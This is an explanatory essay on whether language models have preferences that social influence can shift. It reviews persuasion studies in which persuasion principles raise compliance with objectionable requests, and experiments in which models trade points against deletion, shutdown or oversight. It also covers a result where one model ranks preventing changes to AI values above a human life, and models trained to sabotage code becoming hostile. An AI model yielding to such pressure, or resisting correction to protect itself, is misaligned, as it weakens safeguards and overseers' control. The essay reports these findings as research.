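# Do language model agents have preferences that influence can shape, as it shapes people's?

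## Three answers to the question

Suppose a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks one task over another, then switches to the other after a user pressures it. Researchers disagree about whether the model had a preference before the user spoke, in the thin sense of a disposition to choose one thing over another. They also disagree about whether the pressure acted on that disposition, if there was one, in the way pressure acts on people.

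A group of social scientists answers yes to both parts of the question and calls models "parahuman". Their critics, who hold the role-play view, deny that models have preferences. They argue that a model only continues the text it has before it, known as its context, in the voices of characters that the text calls up. A third group, made up of philosophers, legal scholars and AI researchers, holds the dispositional view. It argues that training gives models dispositions, and that how far these resemble human preferences has to be investigated case by case. None of the three groups bases its case on models feeling anything, so the debate can proceed without a theory of consciousness.

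### The parahuman view

The word "parahuman" comes from *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, May 2026). The study tested the principles of persuasion set out in *Influence* by the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is one of its co-authors. It used requests that developers train models to refuse. Across 126,000 conversations with three models from three companies, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of these increases were statistically significant.

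Their explanation begins with the training text. Books, transcripts and forum threads repeatedly show people deferring to experts, returning favours, standing by what they have already said, and going easier on members of their own group. A network that learns to predict such text learns which cues tend to come before which responses. Post-training, the later stage that turns the predictor into an assistant, reinforces this pattern. Human raters reward answers that strike them as polite, helpful and cooperative. These are the answers a socially competent person would give, but socially competent people also yield to social pressure, so on this account the model learns to yield as well.

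On this account, models respond to influence as people do because they learned from people, and they need not feel obliged or flattered. Meincke and colleagues state that models lack subjective experience and understanding, and in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* Meincke finds it interesting that social cues work on systems that "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience". If the account is right, more than a century of psychological research on authority, group identity and social proof applies to models as well, and a developer who wants to know which pressures a model will yield to can start from that research.

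The explanation accounts for the likeness between models from different companies, which take different approaches to safety training but all start from human text. It also fits the finding that models still gave in when they reasoned in writing before answering. Meincke and colleagues infer from this finding that the susceptibility arises at a level below explicit reasoning. That inference is less secure, because they ran all three models with reasoning switched on, and the only model they tested without it was older and smaller and faced an easier request. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of changing the model.

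"Parahuman" also covers two claims of different strength. The weaker claim is that cues that influence people also influence models in the same direction. The stronger claim is that the cues work by the same mechanism. The difference matters when someone tries to extend a finding to a new setting. If a person yields to keep the speaker's good opinion, anonymity should weaken the effect. Whether anonymity would affect a model depends on why the model yielded. The explanation based on training text and raters supports the weaker claim well but hardly supports the stronger one, since a network could learn to yield to a cue without learning anything that corresponds to the person's reason for yielding. Meincke and colleagues write that they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models.

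The best objection comes from a commentary by Cummins and colleagues, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. It responds to a study that found a model's evaluations shifted after it wrote an essay, but the objection applies more generally. Features of a prompt that look irrelevant can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways. Adding a social cue also adds words, which can change the answers on their own, so a change in behaviour after a social cue is poor evidence of social influence.

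Meincke and colleagues have a good answer to the crude form of the objection, that any change of text would have had the same effect. They paired each persuasive message with a control of similar length, tone and context that left out the persuasive element. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings, whereas a blind sensitivity to wording ought to have raised it in some and lowered it in others. Their answer is weaker against the subtler objection that wording explains part of the effect. The size of the effect varied so much with how they worded each principle that they warn readers not to rank the principles by strength. If the effect came entirely from the messages' social meaning, the wording would have mattered less.

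The appeal to human text faces a further difficulty. The same corpus records people defying experts as well as deferring to them, so learning from it cannot by itself explain why a model yields instead of resisting. Defenders of the view can fairly point out that the raters favour agreeable answers, but that changes the explanation. It now depends on which sort of person training has selected from the many in the corpus, and which sort the model's current context suggests. The role-play view starts from this idea.

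### The role-play view

A base model is a network that has been trained to predict the next word but has had no post-training. It computes *P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ), the probability of each possible next word given the words so far. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The system draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes what happens when developers use such a network for conversation. They give it something like the opening of a play, with a preamble that describes a helpful assistant, some sample dialogue and then the user's words. The most plausible continuation is whatever that character would say next, so the network produces the character's lines.

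They therefore distinguish between the simulator and the simulacra, both of which people call "the model". The simulator is the base model together with the sampling procedure and the user interface, and the simulacra are the characters it can produce. A simulacrum can appear to have preferences, to the extent that the performance is convincing, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". They describe the chatbot's behavior as role-play "all the way down", with no hidden self choosing characters to suit its own ends. A user who coaxes a chatbot into saying something hostile has elicited another character, not revealed a self behind them.

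Set out as an argument about preferences, the view runs as follows:

1. To have a preference, a thing must carry a leaning from one situation into the next.
2. What carries over from one conversation to the next is the network, and the network only assigns probabilities to continuations. It will supply lines for a character who loves risk as readily as for one who hates it.
3. What displays a preference is the character, and the character lasts only as long as the text sustains it.
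4. So nothing in the system both lasts and prefers, and influence has nothing there to shape.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the third step with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and answers truthfully about that object. A chatbot asked to do the same generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without having chosen an object, and when the guesser gives up it names an object that fits them all. If the chatbot generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. They suggest that the system likewise maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and that each new line narrows the range. If preferences work the same way, a model's statement that it prefers poetry to arithmetic adds a line consistent with the conversation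 but does not report an existing preference.

On this view, a persuasive message works more like a stage direction than an argument addressed to someone. It changes which characters are plausible, and the model writes the next line as a character who gives way. The patterns of yielding look human because the scripts come from people, and different text would produce quite different patterns. Cummins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering experimental method, arguing that no analogue of a self is needed to explain how strongly prompts sway answers.

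Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, provide the most developed recent support. Earlier researchers had fitted a single ranking of outcomes to each model's choices. Trhlik and colleagues argue that no single ranking exists, because rankings shift when the same question appears in a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They describe a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances", meaning that each context has its own ranking. The bare question that most researchers use as a baseline is another context, and there is no reason to treat its ranking as the average of the others or as the model's true opinion.

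How developers build models gives them a reason to expect this. Training text comes from communities with very different values, so a network that learns to predict all of it learns a mixture of those values without having to reconcile them. On their reading of the literature, post-training mostly reshapes style and leaves the mixture in place. The models' stance also changed when they changed the job, even though they never told a model to be someone else. They don't fully belong to the role-play camp, though, because they argue only against a fixed, context-free preference system, not against preference as such.

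The role-play view is weakest when applied to models that have had post-training. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and they conceded that it was unclear how further training would affect their metaphor and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down. The assistants people now use have all had a great deal of this training.

Evidence that the line does break down, at least in places, comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Earlier tests had shown that one task was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourites and the other among those it most avoids. They stopped the text just before the result and had the model continue it. Because the model was completing the user's words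 rather than speaking as the assistant, pure prediction should have given the two results about even odds. In the printed example, it gave the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The same lean appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with which. The base model from which the company built Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly stayed near even odds.

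Shanahan and colleagues anticipated results of this kind. They cited work showing that some forms of post-training make models express a desire for self-preservation more often, and argued that taking such a desire literally is no less problematic after training than before it. On their view, training changes the character the model plays but does not create someone who has the desire. Marks and colleagues offer role-play theorists a more specific defence. The assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, including other speakers' lines, so that the character is still the only source of the leaning.

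That may well be right, but the argument's second step assumed that the network was equally ready to play any character. A network that tilts a coin toss towards its assistant's favourite task is not indifferent in that way, whatever the explanation, and the tilt persists across conversations because it lies in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two remarks in the original paper support the same conclusion. Shanahan and colleagues propose to distinguish improvisation from stored information by generating an answer many times, since only made-up answers will vary. By that test, a choice that comes out the same in a hundred fresh conversations is not improvised. They also grant in a footnote that a system could settle on its object in a game of twenty questions by writing it down in a hidden monologue, and many current models do write out their reasoning before they answer.

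So the claim that influence has nothing to shape fits base models better than assistants. The role-play view is still a serious warning about assistants, because much of what looks like a model's preference may be part of the scene it is role-playing.

### The dispositional view

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), including the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. With this definition, they can test by experiment whether a model has preferences without settling who or what is behind its words. They take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. In their experiment, models chose tasks and then carried them out.

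The definition follows a long-standing account of human desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, in turn, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Because each is defined in terms of the other, an observer has to assign both at once, by asking whether the whole pattern of behaviour is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Neither definition includes feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this view narrow dispositionalism, in contrast with wide versions that add dispositions to have conscious experiences.

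Interpretationism, a view drawn from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, leads to much the same conclusion. On Dennett's formulation, any system whose behaviour we predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires really is a believer. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this to language models and adds that the argument doesn't require certainty about interpretationism, which, like every theory of belief and desire, is disputed. A person who gives it some credence, and who accepts that on that theory a model's behaviour would be evidence of desires, should become somewhat more confident that the model has them.

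Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an example from Park and colleagues (2023), who built a simulated town inhabited by language agents, programs that combine a language model with a store of memories and a routine for making plans. One agent's opening description included the goal of a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would tie these conversations together or explain why a party gradually took shape. A role-play theorist could reply that the goal was written into the agent's description, as it would be in a script. The example shows that a goal supplied in text can organise behaviour over time, but not that a model brings any leanings of its own.

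Wang and colleagues take up that further claim, since nobody in their experiments gave the models a goal. They argue that many of the preferences they found are "emergent", in that training objectives do not easily explain them. For instance, developers reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models tended to choose less of it. They even call such preferences private, in roughly the way an individual person's are. This is the boldest claim in the dispositional camp, and it rests on ruling out other explanations. But a preference that post-training does not easily explain could still have an ordinary explanation in the pre-training text, in which many people complain about tedious work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models for comparison, so they could not tell where each preference came from.

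The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues fills part of that gap with an account of how training could produce dispositions at all. It begins exactly where the role-play view does. In pre-training a network learns to simulate a huge cast, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then singles out one member of the cast, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example pairs an input *x* with an approved reply *y*, and the way to foresee its effect is to ask what sort of character would answer *x* with *y*. In the neatest version the network updates like a Bayesian reasoner who is trying to work out who is speaking:

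*P*(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, character) × *P*(character)

Training on a reply gives more weight to characters who would have given it and less to the others. Marks and colleagues doubt that post-training consists only of such updating, partly because of the coin-toss result, but it explains some odd findings. When researchers train a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked, it starts to express hostility towards people when discussing unrelated subjects, because the sort of character who sabotages code is often malicious in other ways. This broad change does not occur when the user's message in each example asks for flawed code, because writing the same code on request is no sign of malice.

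On this account, the preferences belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute beliefs, goals and values to the Assistant, as readers do to a character in a novel, but fraught to attribute them to the network. Such attributions are useful for predicting behavior. Someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful questions can predict that it will also prefer not to undergo retraining that would make it answer them. Marks and colleagues have much in common with Shanahan and colleagues, but differ on whether the character depends only on the current text. If post-training has made one character the default, that character no longer depends on the current text alone, and the third step of the role-play argument fails for it.

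It is unclear how complete this account is. In its short summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the model captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it captures everything. Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of possibilities, from a network that is a neutral engine, with every goal belonging to a character, to one that has alien goals of its own and merely acts the Assistant. One case between these extremes bears directly on what counts as a preference. Suppose developers train a system to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. No character wants engagement, and each is sincere while it lasts, yet the whole system reliably acts to keep the user talking. On a dispositional definition, the system has a preference for engagement, even though interviewing the characters would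 not reveal it.

One objection to the dispositional view is that dispositions are not enough for desire. Some philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so. If they are right and models feel nothing, models desire nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a person could act from duty and take no pleasure in it, and that we could recognise the desires of visiting aliens while still unsure whether they were conscious. Even if a critic reserves the word "desire" for beings with feelings and calls the model's leanings something else, the questions about whether influence shifts them remain the same.

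A more troubling worry is that the view is too easily satisfied. A thermometer behaves as if it had beliefs about the weather. The larger problem is that any record of choices fits some list of conditional dispositions. If a model picks one option when asked plainly, another in a news article and a third in a school essay, a defender of the view can credit it with three dispositions, each with its own triggering condition, and keep adding conditions as results come in. The view then fits every possible result, so it no longer claims anything about the model.

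Dennett's answer to the thermometer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, is that behaviour we can interpret as rational counts as belief and desire only when that interpretation explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. We can fully understand a thermometer without crediting it with opinions. A language model is a harder case, because the rival explanations are that it continues the text plausibly or repeats what training rewarded. Saying that the model prefers something is a better explanation only if it predicts choices that those two would not lead us to expect. It could do so if the model's preferences depended on a few conditions that held across many settings, but not if the list of conditions were endless. People are blunter with their friends than with their managers, and nobody concludes from this that they have no preferences. Trhlik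 and colleagues emphasise variation, but they found that the broad ordering between categories of outcome stayed largely intact across contexts and that the shifts were structured instead of random. Someone defending the view that models have preferences needs this sort of pattern, although it falls well short of one fixed ranking.

Representationalists will still be unconvinced, because they think belief and desire depend on what goes on inside a system. For them, well-ordered choices, however many, can't settle whether a system has preferences without evidence about the states that produce those choices. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists about belief.

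### Where the views part

A model that defers to an expert fits all three accounts. It can be described as reproducing a human pattern, as playing a character whose script has just changed, or as having a trained disposition that the expert's arrival triggers. More such demonstrations will not distinguish between these accounts, but five other features of model behaviour could.

Evidence about whether a model's choices are stable across settings helps mainly in deciding between the role-play and dispositional views. Both are compatible with moderate variation, so extreme results are the most informative. If choices stayed the same in every setting, it would be hard to attribute them to the scene. If they changed with every trivial rewording, there would be no disposition to describe. Whether choices carry over into action raises the same issue and matters more to users, because a model may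 state its preferences in one scene and do its work in another.

The hardest test for the parahuman view, at least for its stronger claim, is how a message changes an agent's behaviour. If researchers removed the social meaning from a message, kept everything else, and found that the effect remained, social psychology would have predicted the right behaviour for the wrong reason and would be an unreliable guide to new cases. Measurements inside the network also bear on this question, and they are the evidence the representationalist wants.

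Any answer has to account for the fact that a conversation does not ordinarily change a deployed model's weights. A person persuaded on Monday may still hold the new view on Friday, but a model starts a new conversation as it was before, unless the system has kept notes or its developers have trained it further. Anyone who argues that influence works on models much as it does on people must either limit the claim to a single conversation or find an equivalent of lasting change in memory and training.

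The predictions below follow from each side's arguments, but the people making those arguments have committed to only some of the predictions. Meincke and colleagues in particular have said little about internal states.

| Point of disagreement | Parahuman view | Role-play view | Dispositional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stability:** do choices hold when wording and setting change? | About as well as people's do. The rewordings that sway people sway models, and rewordings that people would ignore have little effect. | Only while the surrounding text suggests the same character. Changes that no person would notice can overturn a choice. | A broad ordering holds across settings. Where choices vary, they vary in regular ways that a short list of conditions can describe. |
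| **Action:** do stated preferences predict what a model does? | Partly, with a gap between word and deed like the human one. | Only when the statement and the act belong to the same scene. | Choices that a model must act on predict its later choices. Bare statements are a weaker guide. |
| **Route of influence:** why does a social cue work? | Because of its social meaning. A matched message without that meaning does much less. | Because it changes which continuation is likely. Text with no social meaning can do as much. | Because it triggers a disposition that training produced. The route may or may not resemble the human one, and each case needs its own test. |
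| **Internal states:** what lies between cue and choice? | States that register the social situation, such as who is speaking and how many agree. | States that represent characters and genres, none of them the model's own. | States that track how strongly the model favours an option and that change its choices when researchers alter them, whether or not anything is felt. |
| **Persistence:** how long does an influence last? | Through the rest of the conversation, as a changed attitude would. Anything longer needs memory or training. | As long as the text that caused it stays in the context and nothing later overrides it. | Influence through context ends with the context. Influence through training lasts, and spreads to related behaviour. |

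## Do a model's choices agree with each other across wording and setting?

Much of the case for stable preferences in language models rests on one study, *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only a single letter as the answer. From the answers they fitted a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that models tended to choose the outcome with the higher utility.

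Anyone can fit numbers to a set of choices, so the finding depends on how well the numbers fit. The fitted numbers predicted the choices of large models better than those of small ones. Large models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles. The largest models did so in less than 1% of triples.

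The fitted utilities also agreed with other kinds of choices. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. Agreement was weaker when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the two-option format with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. On these questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

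To test whether rewording changed the rankings, the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, altered capitalisation and punctuation, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software engineering text. The rankings stayed highly correlated, though the published checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For those two models, at least, trivial rewording doesn't overturn the whole ranking, contrary to an extreme version of the role-play view.

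No human subjects answered the questions, but people would probably do well on the cycle test too. The outcomes range from kayaks to asteroid impacts, so few of the choices are close, and anyone with ordinary values would put most triples in the same order every time. The low rate of cycles therefore shows that large models have a broad ordering. It shows much less about how they choose between outcomes of similar value, and nothing about how they choose when doing a different job.

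### The same choice inside a different task

Trhlik and colleagues kept the options the same but changed the task. They asked each question on its own, and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They named the task at the top of the prompt and, after the options, told the model to reason within that task before choosing. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

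In their first experiment, models compared 15 countries, two at a time, on four matters of taste, such as which has the better "vibes", and two matters of fact, life expectancy and how democratic the country is. Five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts made 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of them. The rate was 40% for matters of taste and, more surprisingly, 31% for matters of fact.

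At the study's threshold, chance alone would produce differences in about 5% of comparisons. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, produced differences at that rate in Llama 70B. Paraphrasing the question produced them in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the context in 22 of 60 (37%). The analysis excluded the roughly one in five choices that changed when the options swapped places, so the 37% covers only choices that stayed the same in either order.

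In every model, the bare question moved the ranking towards the richer countries of the Global North, compared with that model's average over all contexts, and the video script moved it towards the Global South. Random instability would not push five models from three countries in the same direction.

The second experiment used a shorter list of 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and threats to the model itself. The overall order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between one context and another, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events such as nuclear war moved least, and the order varied most among human lives, animals and the model's own survival. Comparisons that involved the Reddit post produced rank shifts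 39% larger than the rest.

The exchange rates, meaning the value of one outcome divided by the value of another, varied more across the five contexts than the ranks did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

An invented example shows what that can do. Suppose a model advises a hospital on spending, and in one context it treats preventing a death as worth $2 million. A safety programme would prevent ten deaths at a cost of $35 million. The model values the programme at $20 million and advises against it. In a context where the rate is 2.47 times as high, each death counts for $4.94 million, the programme is worth $49.4 million, and the model recommends it. Nothing about the hospital or the programme has changed. (The dollar figures and the programme are invented, and the sums assume that ten deaths count ten times as much as one.)

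The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of the five contexts. For the median pair, the average shift between two contexts was 1.55, which would put the value of the invented programme at $31 million, still too little. For money against human life, the median spread across the five contexts was 1.89, which would put it at $37.8 million, just enough. Context can therefore change a decision only when it is close.

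Some of the spread also comes from how it is measured. Noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest, even if context had no effect, and small errors change a ratio greatly when its denominator is close to zero. A fitted utility reflects how reliably a model chooses an outcome over others, which is only indirect evidence of how much of one thing the model would give up for another.

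Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of two outcomes also changed with context, and this comparison doesn't depend on ratios. When the model was writing a school essay, in six of the seven regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in none in the other three contexts. Someone who had tested only the bare question would have concluded that the model always puts the human life first.

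Trhlik and colleagues had no human participants, so it is hard to say whether people would be more consistent. A columnist who picks the country with the "coolest" people for a newspaper might well pick another for a Reddit post, because she would be choosing what suits the piece. The models may be doing the same, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it infers the user expects. But people would presumably give the same answer about life expectancy in both places, so the models' shifts on matters of fact are harder to explain this way.

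### How a model can be coherent and still change with the context

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models make more coherent choices. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested, was the most sensitive to context and that Llama 8B was the least. Coherence and sensitivity to context are different measures, so both findings can be true.

Let *U*(*x*, *c*) be the value a model gives outcome *x* in context *c*. The model is coherent within a context if these values put all the outcomes in one order, and invariant if that order is the same in every context. A model that ranks a medical cure above a fortune in every news article, but a fortune above a cure in every Reddit post, is coherent in each context but not invariant. A model that answers almost at random everywhere is barely coherent but nearly invariant, because it has hardly any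 ranking for the context to change.

A more capable model makes fewer random errors, so its choices within one context fit together better. It also picks up more from each context about the audience and the kind of writing, so its choices could plausibly differ more between contexts.

| Model | Country comparisons with a significant shift (of 60) | Average change in an outcome's rank between contexts | Share of rank changes that were significant | Highest exchange rate relative to lowest, median pair |
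|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 15 | 2.7 places | 12% | 1.69 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 2.9 places | 18% | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 3.0 places | 29% | 2.33 |
| Llama 70B | 22 | 1.5 places | 17% | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 2.6 places | 33% | 3.68 |

The results of Trhlik and colleagues support this explanation only in part. Outcomes changed rank by about as much in Llama 8B as in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but far more of Sonnet's changes were statistically significant, as we would expect if Llama 8B's answers were noisier and real shifts in them were harder to detect. Llama 70B had the smallest rank changes of the five models. The exchange rates were more widely spread in Sonnet, but five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend.

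These results are too mixed to settle the dispute between the role-play and dispositional views. They fit the dispositional view somewhat better, because the broad order of preferences stays the same across contexts, and a given context shifts different models' choices in the same direction. But that view holds only if few contexts affect choices, and nobody has tested more than a handful.

### Choices when more is at stake

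If a person would rather have an apple than a pear, improving the apple should not make them choose the pear. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on this principle for the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT). They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-rung "ladder" for each outcome. One ladder has a person being happy for ten minutes in the middle, a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom, and the most intense happiness of their life at the top.

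The models chose between every rung and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a better rung over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, this held throughout only 59.5% of the seven-rung series. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell the rungs apart.

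The slides for *Incoherent Values?* give an example in which the model GLM-4.5 chose between different levels of happiness and saving one alligator from death. It chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than it chose mild, low-key happiness, and it chose the most intense happiness less often than the next level down. If such a dip takes the rate from above half to below half, the preferences can form a cycle: the model prefers happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to happiness.

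The 59.5% pass rate understates how consistent the choices are. A series fails if any of its six steps goes down, even from 50% to 48%, which would not create a cycle. If the steps failed independently, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that each step kept the right order about 92% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues call the test deliberately unforgiving, and with a less strict statistic they found that the choices mostly rose with the rungs.

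A second feature of the test, that a flat series also passes, makes it hard to compare models. If a model always saves the alligator, whatever happiness is on offer, its choices never dip, which is coherent but shows little about how it weighs happiness. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of series with a clear trend, 58%. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the lowest score of any assistant, 25.3%, and a clear trend in 86% of its series. Part of the gap between their scores comes from how often the rung affected their choices.

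With that caution, the scores give little support to the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Among the three GPT-5.4 models tested without reasoning, the mid-sized one scored 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. But developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so size is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Ajayi and colleagues also tested six models both with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the score in five of them and lowered it in GLM-4.5.

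The incoherence was worst on questions of religion and personal freedom and mildest on questions of life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This would fit the role-play view, since a model trained on conflicting opinions might produce a different one each time. But the comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about freedom and four about life and species, so their explanation is a hypothesis at best.

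Ajayi and colleagues report no human scores on the same comparisons, and a fair human test would be difficult to run. The models answered each question in isolation, but a person who had just chosen mild happiness over the alligator would remember that choice and might choose happiness on the next question to be consistent.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, mostly varied a penalty instead of a reward. They told eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise their points, where each number was worth that many points. In five versions, picking 3 carried a penalty: less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, there was no penalty, and picking 2 earned the model free time. They ran each version 50 times at every level of penalty severity or free time from 0 to 10.

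A model that weighs the penalty against the points should take the 3 points while the penalty is small and give them up as the penalty grows. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a combination of model and penalty as coherent if the choices shifted substantially and in one direction, whether gradually or in a single jump. Only 5 of the 48 combinations met this standard, and 26 showed no trade-off.

Four of the five involved sharp thresholds. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points when the risk of deletion was zero and refused them at every higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk up to level 4 and refused it from level 5. The zero level was included to check whether the models were merely reacting to the word "deletion", and neither refused at that level.

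The count of 5 in 48 probably understates how orderly the choices were. A single reversal between neighbouring levels disqualified a combination, and with 50 runs at each level, one answer can cause a reversal. GPT-4o's willingness to accept restrictions on its capabilities varied by 90 percentage points over the scale, but this was classed as a weak trade-off because the decline was uneven. At least eight of the 17 combinations classed as weak varied by more than 80 points.

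The 26 flat results also have a simple explanation. The instructions were to maximise points, and a model that always picks 3 is following them. A person told to win a game and threatened with something that would plainly never happen would probably also take the points. Someone who would not sell a kidney at any price shows no trade-off either, but has a very firm preference. Mikaelson and colleagues measured whether models make trade-offs in an orderly way, so a flat result doesn't show that a model's choices contradict each other.

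### Preferences that depend on the answer sheet

A model can answer the same question differently when the answer format changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose citizens had answered the same questions (0.114).

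That is the only human figure in these studies whose size can be compared directly. But it measures how much nations differ from each other, while a human pass mark would measure how much the same people change their answers when the layout changes. Khan and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgements are affected by the design of a rating scale, by judging options together or separately, and by having to give reasons. The comparison still shows that the effect is large enough to matter, because a researcher who used such a survey to decide which country's values a model resembles could get a different country by reversing the list of answers.

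People and models gave similar results on another test. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy, and then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did barely better than chance, both with human survey data and with the answers models gave when told to represent those countries. So for both people and models, a position on one set of values is a poor predictor of the rest.

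Khan and colleagues also examined one of the most widely noticed findings in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They gave GPT-4o pairs drawn from 11 countries and let it answer on a scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of nations appeared. They conclude that the model largely constructs such answers in response to the format, and that it's a mistake to read them as deep biases.

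The result fits another explanation equally well. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that models with no clear preference tend to give the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tends to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. If a researcher asks in both orders, such answers cancel out and the two outcomes tie. Khan and colleagues also asked in both orders, but GPT-4o's forced answers did not cancel out. Something other than the letter made it favour some countries, even though it declined to express a preference when it could.

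A person who believes that all lives count equally might also choose the neutral option when there is one and choose unevenly when forced to pick. In both cases the forced answers show a real tendency, but one that operates only when neutrality is impossible. That tendency would matter if a model had to allocate scarce medicine between two countries, though it would be a poor predictor of how the model talks about those countries when it is free to treat them as equals.

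Khan and colleagues found similar effects in a task closer to ordinary work. They had models judge 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to suggest different cultural values, in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Changing the role significantly shifted the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also shifted three, though not the same three. Ratings on attitudes to hierarchy hardly changed in either case. As when Trhlik and colleagues changed the task, the instability was considerable but uneven, and an evaluator could not have predicted which judgements would stay the same.

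### Who is asking

A model's choices also depend on who is asking, although the evidence for this is thinner. Trhlik and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on testing the model, which reports that paired choices shift substantially with who asks and how. They add that the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

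The model was more consistent in interviews for the same card. According to *Section 5*, a third-party summary of the card's welfare chapter, interviewers questioned the model on 17 aspects of its situation, about 50 times each. Its answers were more consistent than those of earlier Claude models, and leading questions swayed it less. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can describe itself the same way to every interviewer and still choose differently between two options when someone else presents them. In 83% of the interviews, the model warned that training might have made its self-reports unreliable.

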